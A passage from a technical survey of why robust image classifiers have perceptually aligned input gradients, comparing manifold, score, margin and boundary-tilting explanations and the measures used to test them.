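# Measuring whether classifier gradients follow the data manifold or the score of the data

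## Background: input gradients, robust training, manifolds and scores

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class, such as "dog" or "frog". Its input gradient is the vector of derivatives of one of these numbers with respect to the pixel values. The vector has one entry per pixel (three in a colour image), and each entry gives the rate at which the number rises as the corresponding pixel value increases. Plotted as a picture, the input gradient of an ordinary neural network looks like static. If the network has been trained to withstand small malicious changes to its input, the gradient often looks like a rough drawing of the object in the image, even though the network was not trained to produce one. Researchers call such gradients perceptually aligned, and they disagree about the cause. One explanation is that robust gradients lie along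 the surface in pixel space near which real images sit. Another is that they approximate the slope of the data's log-density, and a third is that they line up with the image itself as the classifier's margins grow.

### The input gradient

A classifier's input gradient gives the rate at which its output changes with each input value. Suppose an image consists of two brightness values, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1, and a classifier computes $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 - 1$. It labels the image "light" when the result is positive and "dark" when it is negative. The input gradient is $(3, -1)$, so brightening the first pixel by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, and brightening the second by the same amount lowers it by 0.01. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar two-input example to show that the gradient of a linear model is its weights, which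 are the same for every image.

A deep network is not linear, so its gradient differs from image to image. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) use the gradient as a local substitute for a linear model's weights. Near a given image $x_0$, the network behaves approximately like $w^\top x + b$, where $w$ is the gradient at $x_0$. A single pass of backpropagation, which also computes the weight updates during training, yields $w$.

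Some researchers take the input gradient of a logit, the raw number for a class before softmax turns all the logits into probabilities. Others take the gradient of the loss that training minimizes, usually the cross-entropy $-\log p(y \mid x)$ of the correct label $y$.

Turning the vector into a picture takes further choices, which leave the gradient unchanged but affect what a viewer sees, sometimes a good deal. Simonyan and colleagues put each entry back at its pixel's position, dropped the sign, and kept the largest of the three colour values. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that a few pixels have such large gradients that the rest of the map can come out almost black, and they recommended capping values at about the 99th percentile. They also found that dropping the sign gave clearer pictures for ImageNet photographs, but that the sign is informative for white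 handwritten digits.

### Making a classifier robust

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. The input gradient helps find one because it points in the direction in which the output changes fastest. The simplest attack moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss: $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) used this attack, among others, in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Projected gradient descent, a stronger attack, takes many small steps of this kind and after each one pulls the image back to within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original.

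Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. For a network with parameters $\theta$, it solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation looks for the worst perturbation $\delta$ within radius $\epsilon$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to do well on the perturbed image. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses projected gradient descent for the inner problem, then trains on the perturbed images in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, guarantees that this lowers the outer objective when the functions involved are continuously differentiable. Common networks do not quite meet that condition, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

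Randomized smoothing reaches robustness without an adversary. It replaces a network $f$ by its average over noisy copies of the input,

$$\hat f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x+\varepsilon)],$$

and usually trains $f$ on noisy images too, with the loss $\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\,L(f(x+\varepsilon), y)$. Nobody can compute the average exactly for a large network, so in practice one samples. In return the method gives a guarantee, which adversarial training of large networks does not: the prediction stays constant within a ball around $x$ whose size one can calculate.

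Gradient-norm regularisation, the most direct of the methods, adds the squared length of the input gradient to the loss, $L + \lambda\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2$, so training favours functions that are flat around the data. Ross and Doshi-Velez trace the idea to a 1992 paper by Drucker and Le Cun, who called it double backpropagation and intended it to improve generalisation.

Each method has a parameter that controls how robust the trained classifier is: the radius $\epsilon$, the noise level $\sigma$ or the penalty weight $\lambda$. The three formulas treat every direction in pixel space alike and contain no information about what images look like, so the gradient images from the resulting classifiers were a surprise.

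### How the phenomenon came to light

In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez reported that penalising gradients made them easier to interpret for images of digits and letters. Most of the later work was prompted by an observation in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018), a paper mainly about the accuracy that robust models lose. They plotted loss gradients for ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and part of ImageNet, with no processing except clipping and rescaling. The robust networks' gradients followed edges and other features of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients had no visible pattern. They also ran attacks with a much larger radius than in training. These attacks produced a noisy version of the original image when run on an ordinary network, but often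 produced something resembling a member of another class when run on a robust one. They described these experiments as only exploratory.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the second observation to generate and edit images. To generate an image of a class, they drew a blurry seed from a Gaussian distribution fitted to that class and then followed the robust classifier's gradient towards the class label. With small changes, the same procedure filled in missing regions and turned horses into zebras. On ImageNet, the samples did better than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, on one standard quality measure, the Inception Score (259 against 233), but much worse on another, the Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the high Inception Score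 may not reflect better images. The score is higher when another network makes confident predictions, and their samples are in effect adversarial examples, which tend to fool other networks as well. It is therefore unclear how much of the success is due to image quality.

*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) named the effect "perceptually-aligned gradients" and showed that it also occurs with randomized smoothing, not only with adversarial training. The paper used a smoothed ImageNet network with $\sigma = 0.5$, estimated its gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image at each step, and obtained images that resembled the target class. With a large $\sigma$ the images tended to show one coherent instance of the class, while with a small $\sigma$ they showed parts of it scattered across the picture. Since two quite different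 ways of making a classifier robust produce similar images, robustness itself is the likelier cause, though a few figures from selected networks could not settle that.

The name has since come to cover more than Kaur and colleagues meant by it. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, separate three phenomena:

- The gradient of a robust model at a real image highlights the features that matter to a person and ignores distractors.
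- Following the gradient of a robust model for many steps generates images.
- Averaging an ordinary network's gradients over noisy copies of an image gives a sharper map than the single gradient does.

SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages a network's input gradients over noisy copies of the input. They found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range worked well and that using more than 50 copies changed little. SmoothGrad belongs with the other methods because averaging the gradients estimates the gradient of the network's average output under the noise, which is the input gradient of a smoothed, more robust version of the network.

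Srinivas and colleagues use one term for all three, which is reasonable if they have one cause. But evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another. Highlighting concerns a single gradient at a real photograph, while image generation adds up many gradients at points further and further from any photograph, so a classifier could in principle do one well and the other poorly. Papers do not always separate the two. For example, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, define the property as gradients that agree with human perception, then check for it by running a long targeted attack and looking at the resulting image.

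### Manifold, tangent space and score

The explanations researchers have offered rely on some geometry, and the two-pixel classifier can illustrate most of it. Suppose the two pixels are equally bright in every image the camera produces. If we plot the images as points in a square, they lie on the diagonal line $x_1 = x_2$. The square is pixel space, with dimension $d = 2$, and the diagonal is the data manifold, with dimension $k = 1$. At any point on the diagonal, moving along the tangent direction $(1,1)$ gives other possible images, lighter or darker, while moving along the normal direction $(1,-1)$, at right angles to it, gives images the camera never produces.

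Researchers assume that real photographs lie near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixels. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and Srinivas and colleagues model the surface with 128 dimensions. Because the surface bends, each image has its own tangent space, the set of directions in which a small step stays on the surface. Turning an object slightly or dimming the light would move the image in a tangent direction, while adding speckle would move it mostly in a normal direction, perpendicular to the tangent space.

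Any gradient is the sum of a tangent part and a normal part. For the classifier above, $(3,-1) = (1,1) + (2,-2)$, so the normal part is twice as long as the tangent part. A second classifier, $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, has gradient $(1,1)$, which has no normal part. Yet on the diagonal, where both pixels equal $t$, both classifiers return $2t - 1$. They agree on every image that exists, so we couldn't tell them apart with any amount of ordinary training data.

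Robust training does distinguish $f$ from $g$. A perturbation of length 0.063 moves the light image $(0.6, 0.6)$ to $(0.54, 0.62)$, which is on the decision boundary of $f$. Reaching the boundary of $g$ takes a perturbation of length 0.141, which gives $(0.5, 0.5)$, a valid image halfway between light and dark. Adversarial training with radius 0.1 would therefore penalize $f$ at this image but not $g$, and a gradient-norm penalty would be five times as large for $f$. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, saw something similar in small networks trained on two clouds of points in the plane. The ordinary network's boundary was tilted, so attacks left the region of the data, and training against a stronger adversary removed more of the tilt. It is much harder to establish whether deep networks trained on photographs behave this way, because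 nobody can plot the manifold.

If camera noise makes the two pixels differ slightly, the images form a narrow band around the diagonal, and their probability density $p(x)$ is a ridge, high along the diagonal and falling steeply on both sides. The score is the gradient of the log-density, $\nabla_x \log p(x)$, and it points uphill on this ridge. (Many papers also call a class logit a "score", which is unrelated.) On the crest, the score runs along the diagonal towards the most common brightness levels. Beside the crest, it points mainly across the band, back to the diagonal. If the band is a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.3 along the diagonal and 0.01 across it, then at a point one standard deviation out in both directions the score has a component of about 3.3 along the diagonal and 100 across it. So "the gradient follows the manifold" and "the gradient follows the score" can be very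 different claims about the same point.

The density of photographs is unknown, but a diffusion model provides an estimate of its score. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (Kawar, Ganz and Elad, 2022) describes diffusion models as generating an image by starting from pure noise and gradually removing it with a denoising network. If $D(x,\sigma)$ is the denoiser's best guess at the clean image behind $x$ at noise level $\sigma$, the estimated score is the denoiser's correction divided by the noise variance, $(D(x,\sigma) - x)/\sigma^2$. Strictly, this is an estimate of the score of the data density after blurring by noise of that level, which widens the density's ridge.

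### Why looking is weak evidence

People first noticed all three phenomena by looking at images, and for some years visual inspection was more or less the only method for studying them. Ganz and colleagues call perceptual alignment a qualitative trait with no quantitative metric. The 2020 survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* likewise cautions that claims about the human alignment of robust models rest mostly on visualisations.

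A sharp map can have almost nothing to do with what the model computes. Guided backpropagation, a popular variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produces sharp maps. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a small convolutional network with random weights and enough filters, the guided map is approximately the input image, whichever class is chosen. The true gradient of the same network is random noise, as it should be for a network that has learned nothing. In a trained network, the guided maps also hardly changed between classes, while the true gradient looked worse but changed a great deal.

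Adebayo and colleagues reached a compatible result by experiment. They took a trained ImageNet network, replaced its weights with random ones layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the saliency maps. Guided backpropagation was insensitive to the randomisation. Plain gradients changed, so they passed the test. When they multiplied the gradient by the input image, a common way to make the map look cleaner, the outline of a bird stayed visible even after they had randomised several blocks of layers, because the outline came from the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that some of these conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks in the experiment. That is a fair concern about the test, but it doesn't affect the proof by Nie and colleagues.

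Robust gradients are true derivatives, so these results do not show that they are uninformative. But the results do mean, as Kim and colleagues argue, that we cannot infer that a gradient reflects what the model uses because it looks right. We also cannot dismiss a gradient because it looks wrong. For example, the gradient $(3,-1)$ looks wrong for a camera whose pixels always agree, but it describes that classifier exactly.

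Even a true gradient can mislead if it is the gradient of a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit therefore leaves the predictions unchanged but adds $\nabla h$ to every logit gradient. If $h(x) = a^\top x$, where $a$ is a photograph of a cat with its pixel values scaled up, every logit gradient looks like a cat, whatever the input image or class. Adding $h$ does not change the loss gradients, although Srinivas and Fleuret show that these too can differ widely between models whose losses barely differ.

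## The competing explanations and what they claim

A fourth explanation is that robust training removes a tilt from the decision boundary. Like the explanations based on the manifold, the score and the image itself, it is a claim about the gradient's direction, so the same notation works for all four.

### Off-manifold robustness

Srinivas and colleagues start from a difference in sensitivity. They call a model off-manifold robust if perturbations at right angles to the manifold change its output much less than random perturbations do. To measure this at an image $x$, draw Gaussian noise $u$, let $P$ be the projection onto the tangent space at $x$, and keep only the normal part of the noise, $u_{\text{off}} = (I-P)u$. Their measure is the ratio

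$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\big(f(x+u)-f(x)\big)^2},$$

which is 0 if normal perturbations have no effect. They define a second ratio for the gradient, the share of its squared length that lies off the manifold:

$$\frac{\|(I-P)\nabla f(x)\|^2}{\|\nabla f(x)\|^2}.$$

They prove that the two ratios are equal when the noise is small. Close to $x$, the change in output $f(x+u)-f(x)$ is approximately $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the noise is independent across pixels with variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $(\nabla f\cdot u)^2$ is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. For the normal part of the noise, the same calculation gives $\sigma^2\|(I-P)\nabla f\|^2$. Dividing one by the other cancels $\sigma^2$ and leaves the second ratio.

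For the two-pixel classifier $f(x) = 3x_1 - x_2 - 1$, the tangent and normal parts of the gradient have squared lengths 2 and 8, so both ratios are 0.8. For $g(x) = x_1 + x_2 - 1$, both ratios are 0. Because these classifiers are linear, the two ratios are equal for noise of any size. For a deep network, they are equal only in the limit of small noise, and Srinivas and colleagues note that extending the result to larger noise would require assumptions about the manifold's curvature.

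The theorem makes one test of the account circular. The tangent fraction $\tau$ is the length of the gradient's tangent part divided by the length of the whole gradient. By Pythagoras, the second ratio is $1-\tau^2$, so the small-noise measure of off-manifold robustness is also $1-\tau^2$. An experiment that finds that off-manifold robust models have gradients close to the tangent space has therefore measured one quantity in two ways, and the correlation is not independent evidence. Srinivas and colleagues avoid this circularity in their main comparison by plotting off-manifold robustness against the gradient's perceptual similarity to a diffusion model's score.

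### The gradient of the Bayes classifier

The theorem gives no reason why a tangent gradient should look like anything in particular. For that, Srinivas and colleagues turn to the Bayes classifier, which outputs the true probability of each class given the image. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log p(i \mid x) = \log p(x\mid i) + \log p(i) - \log p(x).$$

Differentiating with respect to $x$ removes the class frequency $p(i)$ and leaves the score of class $i$ minus the score of the data as a whole. The overall density is a weighted sum of the class densities, and its score works out as the average of the class scores, each weighted by the probability of its class at $x$. So

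$$\nabla_x \log p(i\mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x\mid i) - \sum_j p(j\mid x)\,\nabla_x \log p(x\mid j).$$

With two classes, the right-hand side simplifies to the difference between the two class scores times the probability of the other class. When a Bayes classifier assigns one class a probability near 1, the gradient of that class's log-probability is therefore very small, though it still has a direction.

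Anything that the class scores have in common cancels in the subtraction. Srinivas and colleagues use this to separate signal from distractor. They define the distractor as the largest set of pixels whose values are statistically independent of the label, such as an unrelated background behind a cat or a dog, and the signal as the rest. The distractor cancels because it contributes equally to every class score and the class probabilities add up to one. They conclude that the Bayes classifier's gradient lies on the "signal manifold", meaning that it is tangent to the data manifold and zero on distractor pixels. They hypothesize that gradients are perceptually aligned if and only if they have this property. For plain handwritten digits on an empty background, they consider the whole image to be signal, so the property reduces to tangency.

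Two steps in the proof need assumptions beyond the definitions. The first is that the class scores are tangent to the manifold, which Srinivas and colleagues take to be true by definition. But if the images of one class lie on a line and those of the other lie on a parallel line slightly to one side, the Bayes classifier's gradient points from one line to the other, at right angles to both. The second is the cancellation, which fails if the label records whether two random pixels match. Neither pixel alone carries information about the label, so under the definition one of them is a distractor, yet the Bayes classifier depends on both. This second problem is probably harmless for objects photographed against unrelated backgrounds. I am less confident that the first is harmless, because nobody knows how far apart the classes of real photographs lie.

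### Why robust training would have this effect

The Bayes classifier is an ideal, and the account also needs a reason why robust networks should resemble it. Srinivas and colleagues offer two informal arguments. A gradient-norm penalty splits into a tangent part and a normal part:

$$\lambda\|\nabla f\|^2 = \lambda\|P\nabla f\|^2 + \lambda\|(I-P)\nabla f\|^2.$$

The network can classify the training images only if its output changes along the manifold, so shrinking the tangent part of the gradient eventually raises the classification loss. Shrinking the normal part does not raise this loss, as with the change from $f$ to $g$. The argument also implies that making the network more robust along the manifold must reduce its accuracy.

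Their other argument concerns linear models, where weight decay is the counterpart of the gradient penalty. Weight decay makes the weight vector a weighted sum of the training inputs. If the inputs all lie in a flat subspace, so does the weight vector, which is the model's gradient with respect to its input.

Neither argument is a proof for deep networks. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge having no rigorous explanation of why robust training produces off-manifold robustness, and suggest that formalising the penalty argument under simplifying assumptions might provide one. An explanation is needed because accuracy on the data does not constrain the normal part of the gradient. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) restates a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues that one can add to a model a function that is zero everywhere on the manifold but has almost any chosen gradient at right angles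 to it. The difference between $f$ and $g$, which is $2(x_1 - x_2)$, is a function of this kind. The paper adds that the normal part is not arbitrary in trained networks, since the architecture, the optimiser and any explicit penalties constrain it.

A theorem in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) partly fills the gap. It covers two-layer ReLU networks, whose hidden units replace negative values with zero, trained with weight decay and a close variant of adversarial training. As the data and the network grow, and the attack radius and weight decay shrink at suitable rates, the trained networks, or at least a subsequence of them, converge to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises the average size of the gradient plus a measure of complexity. The penalty argument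 depends on this kind of selection. But the theorem assumes that the data density is positive throughout the input region, so there is no thin manifold and no off-manifold direction.

Lunk and colleagues also set out to explain something narrower than perceptual alignment. When the attack limits the change to each pixel separately, their theorem measures the gradient by the sum of its absolute entries, which favours gradients with many entries near zero. In their experiments, training against attacks of limited Euclidean length did not increase one standard measure of sparsity. Srinivas and colleagues obtained recognisable gradients with Euclidean attacks, so sparsity cannot fully explain why gradients are recognisable.

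Some later work nevertheless treats the matter as settled. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, write that the mechanism "explains why" robust models' gradients tend to follow the manifold. They attribute it to training a classifier to be more robust off the manifold than on it, but the standard methods do not train for that difference. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), by contrast, cites the signal manifold only as a possible explanation of why robustness predicts how much private information an attacker can recover from a model.

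### Logits as log-densities

Srinivas and Fleuret connect gradients to the score without mentioning a manifold. Given a classifier with logits $f_i(x)$, they define a joint density over images and labels,

$$p_\theta(x, i) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{Z},$$

where the constant $Z$ makes the total probability one. Applying Bayes' rule to this density gives back the softmax probabilities exactly. A softmax classifier therefore contains an implicit model of how the images of each class are distributed. If the classes are equally common, then

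$$\nabla_x \log p_\theta(x\mid i) = \nabla_x f_i(x),$$

because $Z$ does not depend on $x$. The logit gradient is the score of the implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that logit gradients look structured to the extent that this implicit density matches the true one.

A logit's gradient equals the score of the implicit class density even in a network with random weights, as long as $Z$ is finite, so only the match between that density and the true class density can be tested. Learning to classify does not guarantee a match, because adding the same function $h(x)$ to every logit leaves the predictions unchanged but multiplies every implicit class density by $e^{h(x)}$, up to a constant. If the match were perfect, a logit gradient would contain the whole class score, including the part due to the background and the component that points back towards the manifold. Much of this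 cancels in the log-probability gradient of the Bayes classifier.

Srinivas and Fleuret developed the idea for ordinary networks, whose gradients they describe as already highly structured. They extend it to robust networks by way of score matching, a method for fitting a density by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\operatorname{tr}\nabla_x^2\log p_\theta(x) + \tfrac12\|\nabla_x\log p_\theta(x)\|^2\Big].$$

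The squared-gradient term in score matching also appears in gradient-norm regularisation, and the paper conjectures that score matching and adversarial training may have similar effects, leaving the proof to future work. But score matching also has a trace term, a sum of second derivatives, which makes the log-density bend downwards around the training images and so puts them on peaks. A gradient penalty without that term favours a flat density.

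### Margins and input alignment

Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, start from the distance $\rho(x)$ between an image and the nearest decision boundary. For a linear classifier that labels images by the sign of $w\cdot x$, the distance is

$$\rho(x) = \frac{|w\cdot x|}{\|w\|}.$$

Since $w$ is the gradient, the right-hand side is also the input alignment, which is the absolute inner product of the image and its gradient, divided by the gradient's length. Robustness therefore equals input alignment for this classifier. For an image of given length, both are largest when the gradient is parallel to the image. Etmann and colleagues propose that the gradients of robust classifiers look more interpretable because structures from the image reappear in them as this alignment grows.

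A constant term $b$ breaks the equality, because the distance becomes $|w\cdot x + b|/\|w\|$ while the alignment stays the same. At the image $(0.6, 0.6)$, the classifier $f$ has an alignment of 0.38 and a distance of 0.06, and $g$ has 0.85 and 0.14. Measuring brightness from mid-grey instead of black changes the image to $(0.1, 0.1)$ and removes the constant from both classifiers. The alignments then drop to 0.06 and 0.14, equal to the distances, although the classifiers' outputs and gradients have not changed. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn that alignment depends on how one represents the image.

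The linear result carries over to a ReLU network without biases. Doubling the image then doubles every logit, and a theorem of Euler's on functions that scale in this way gives $f_i(x) = x\cdot\nabla_x f_i(x)$. With biases $b_k$, Etmann and colleagues prove that

$$f_i(x) = x\cdot\nabla_x f_i(x) + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f_i(x)}{\partial b_k}.$$

The bias term stays constant within each region of pixel space where the network is linear. To estimate the distance to a rival class, take the difference between the two logits, and write $v$ for its gradient and $\beta$ for the difference between the bias terms. For the rival whose boundary is nearest by this estimate, the linearised distance $\tilde\rho$ satisfies

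$$\tilde\rho(x) \le \frac{|x\cdot v|}{\|v\|} + \frac{|\beta|}{\|v\|}.$$

A large distance therefore requires either a high alignment or a large bias term, and when the bias term is large, the link between distance and alignment is weak. People usually plot the gradient of a single logit instead of $v$, which adds a further error. These gaps matter in practice, since Etmann and colleagues found no visible correlation between distance and alignment across individual ImageNet images, although the medians rose together as they made the network more robust.

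Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, reach a similar geometry by a different argument. They call a classifier normal-aligned if, at every training input, the gradient of each logit is a multiple of that input. They prove that such a classifier minimises the training loss under a limit on the size of its gradients and offsets, and that it is as robust as possible around the training points within a restricted class of locally linear models. The proofs require "sparse" data, meaning that a model can change its loss on one example without affecting the others. They intend the theory for cases where the manifold hypothesis fails. On a subset of handwritten digits, alignment fell as they added data augmentation. Exact alignment would also be a strange explanation, since the gradients for all classes would be the same picture, differing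 only in scale and sign.

### Boundary tilting

Kim and colleagues build on Tanay and Griffin's 2016 explanation of adversarial examples, which is that an ordinary network's decision boundary tilts along directions in which the data hardly vary. The tilt does little harm on real images, because they do not spread out in those directions, but it brings the boundary close to the images. Kim and colleagues conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. Since the loss gradient is generally perpendicular to the boundary, removing the tilt would turn the gradient towards the directions in which the data do vary.

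They give no formula, but one follows from elementary geometry if the boundary and the manifold are both flat. Let $\theta$ be the angle between the gradient and the tangent space. Then

$$\text{distance to the boundary} = \cos\theta \times \text{distance to the boundary along the manifold}.$$

For $f$, the angle is about 63 degrees, which reduces the distance from 0.141 to 0.063. The factor $\cos\theta$ is the tangent fraction, so in the flat case, removing the tilt and becoming off-manifold robust are the same change. Kim and colleagues tested their conjecture only on the two clouds of points and left the theory for later work.

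The argument is less exact when the boundary is curved, because the gradient at a photograph is perpendicular to the surface of equal loss through that photograph, and that surface may not be parallel to the boundary some distance away. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured boundaries around CIFAR-10 test images and found that adversarial training makes them flatter and moves them further from the images. Flatter boundaries bring robust networks closer to the case in which the formulas for distance, alignment and tilt hold exactly. However, a flat boundary can still be tilted, and they leave the connection with Tanay and Griffin's work to future research.

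*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) offers another geometric explanation of adversarial examples. It attributes them to the excessive dimension of a network's "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a concept. The paper found that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. The network defines this manifold, not the data, and the explanation concerns vulnerability to attack, so it does not by itself predict which way an input gradient should point.

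## The measures and what each one ignores

Testing any of these explanations requires a measure of how closely a gradient follows the direction the explanation predicts. Researchers use several such measures, and the same gradient can do well on one and badly on another. For example, suppose a classifier's gradient at a three-pixel image $x=(0,1,0)$ is $g=(3,4,0)$, which has length 5. Suppose also that the manifold near $x$ is a line with tangent direction $(1,0,0)$, and that the score at $x$ is $s=(-1,0,0)$, so the data become denser as the first pixel gets darker.

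The tangent part of $g$ is $(3,0,0)$, so the tangent fraction is $3/5=0.6$. The cosine of the angle between $g$ and the score is $g\cdot s/(\|g\|\|s\|)=-3/5=-0.6$. The input alignment is $|x\cdot g|/\|g\|=4/5=0.8$, and its maximum for an image of this length is 1. So the gradient resembles the image, lies partly along the manifold and points away from the denser data. An experimenter would report success from the input alignment alone but failure from the cosine alone.

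The table lists each measure with its chance level, the value expected if $g$ were a random vector in $d$ dimensions with no preferred direction. $P$ is the projection onto the $k$-dimensional tangent space, and $a$ and $b$ are the gradient and the score converted into images.

| Measure | Formula | Range | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent fraction | $\lVert Pg\rVert/\lVert g\rVert$ | 0 to 1 | about $\sqrt{k/d}$ |
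| Cosine with a reference direction $r$ | $g\cdot r/(\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert)$ | −1 to 1 | 0, give or take $1/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Cosine with the vector $\Delta x$ to the nearest point of another class | $g\cdot \Delta x/(\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert \Delta x\rVert)$ | −1 to 1 | 0, give or take $1/\sqrt{d}$ |
| Input alignment | $\lvert x\cdot g\rvert/\lVert g\rVert$ | 0 to $\lVert x\rVert$ | about $0.8\,\lVert x\rVert/\sqrt{d}$ |
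| LPIPS similarity | $1-\mathrm{LPIPS}(a,b)$ | at most 1 | no formula |

The example has only three pixels, so all of its values could easily arise by chance. A random vector has a tangent fraction of at least 0.6 with a given line 40 per cent of the time. Real images have thousands of pixels, so chance levels are usually much lower and even small values can be informative.

### Tangent fraction

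The chance level of the tangent fraction is its typical value for a random vector. On average, a random vector's squared length is spread evenly over $d$ perpendicular directions, $k$ of which are tangent, so the tangent part has $k/d$ of the squared length, or about $\sqrt{k/d}$ of the length. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) calculate a baseline of about 0.1 for a set of generated digits with $k=10$ and $d=1024$. The fraction for a single random vector is usually between 0.05 and 0.15. They count gradients as related to the manifold only if their average fraction is significantly above the baseline.

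The baseline depends on choices that have nothing to do with the classifier. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged the same digits to 256 by 256 pixels, the manifold still had 10 dimensions but the baseline fell to 0.012. For CIFAR-10 they used 144 dimensions, which gives a baseline of 0.22. A tangent fraction of 0.3 is therefore far above chance on the enlarged digits but close to chance on CIFAR-10. Dividing by the baseline doesn't make the datasets comparable either, because the maximum ratio is 81 on the enlarged digits and 4.6 on CIFAR-10. If $k$ equals $d$, every vector has a tangent fraction of 1. For this reason Bordt and colleagues avoided the most realistic autoencoders, whose internal codes are nearly as large as the images.

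A random vector is also a weak baseline. The tangent directions of image manifolds tend to be smooth images, so blurred random noise would probably beat the baseline too, without any classifier. A fraction above $\sqrt{k/d}$ therefore shows little more than that the gradient is not pure noise.

The tangent fraction is the same for $g$ and $-g$, although one raises the output and the other lowers it. The measure also treats all tangent directions alike, which matters more. Bordt and colleagues point out that a vector drawn at random from the tangent space looks structured and has a tangent fraction of 1, but has no connection with the classifier and usually none with the class. Similarly, if a photograph contains a second object that is irrelevant to the label, changes to that object are tangent too. They conclude that lying in the tangent space can be necessary for a good explanation but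 is not sufficient, and that relevance has to be checked with other tests, such as removing pixels and retraining.

A gradient can follow the score exactly and still have a low tangent fraction. In the earlier example of a noisy two-pixel camera, the score at a point one standard deviation out in both directions had a component of 3.3 along the manifold and 100 across it. A gradient equal to that score has a cosine of 1 with the score but a tangent fraction of 0.03, far below the baseline of 0.71.

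### Cosine with a reference direction

A cosine compares the gradient $g$ with one particular vector and keeps the sign, so it is a stricter test than the tangent fraction. The tangent fraction is the highest cosine between $g$ and any tangent direction, so if the reference direction lies in the tangent space, its cosine with $g$ can't exceed the tangent fraction.

The cosine between random vectors averages zero and has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, which is the tangent baseline with $k=1$. That is 0.03 for the small digits and 0.018 for CIFAR-10. A cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is therefore more than five standard deviations from chance, but the reference direction accounts for only 1 per cent of the gradient's squared length. Both facts are worth reporting because a tiny cosine can be as statistically significant as a large one.

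*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticises comparing two classifiers by the cosine over their whole gradients, because the cosine treats every pixel as an active contributor, while robust classifiers suppress many pixels. A pixel where the gradient is near zero actually adds almost nothing to the inner product, but if the reference is large there, the pixel still adds to the reference's length and so lowers the cosine. For example, if a gradient equals the reference on the quarter of the image that holds the object and is zero elsewhere, and the reference is equally strong everywhere, the cosine is only 0.5. This is a problem for comparisons with the score, because the Bayes classifier's gradient is zero on an unrelated background and the score is not. The background would therefore lower the cosine even for this ideal gradient.

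*Quantifying the Preferential Direction of the Model Gradient in Adversarial Training* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Schroeder and Tasdizen, 2020) uses a reference direction that depends on the label. This direction, $\Delta x$, runs from an image to the nearest possible image of the other class. A 3 and a 5 have similar lower halves, so $\Delta x$ would be near zero there and concentrated in the upper half. The paper compares $\Delta x$ with the gradient of the loss, which should point towards the other class, so the cosine between them is positive for a good classifier.

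They also prove a link to robustness. If the classifier is linear around two images $x_0$ and $x_1$ of opposite classes, then

$$\rho(x_0)+\rho(x_1)=\|x_1-x_0\|\times\cos\theta,$$

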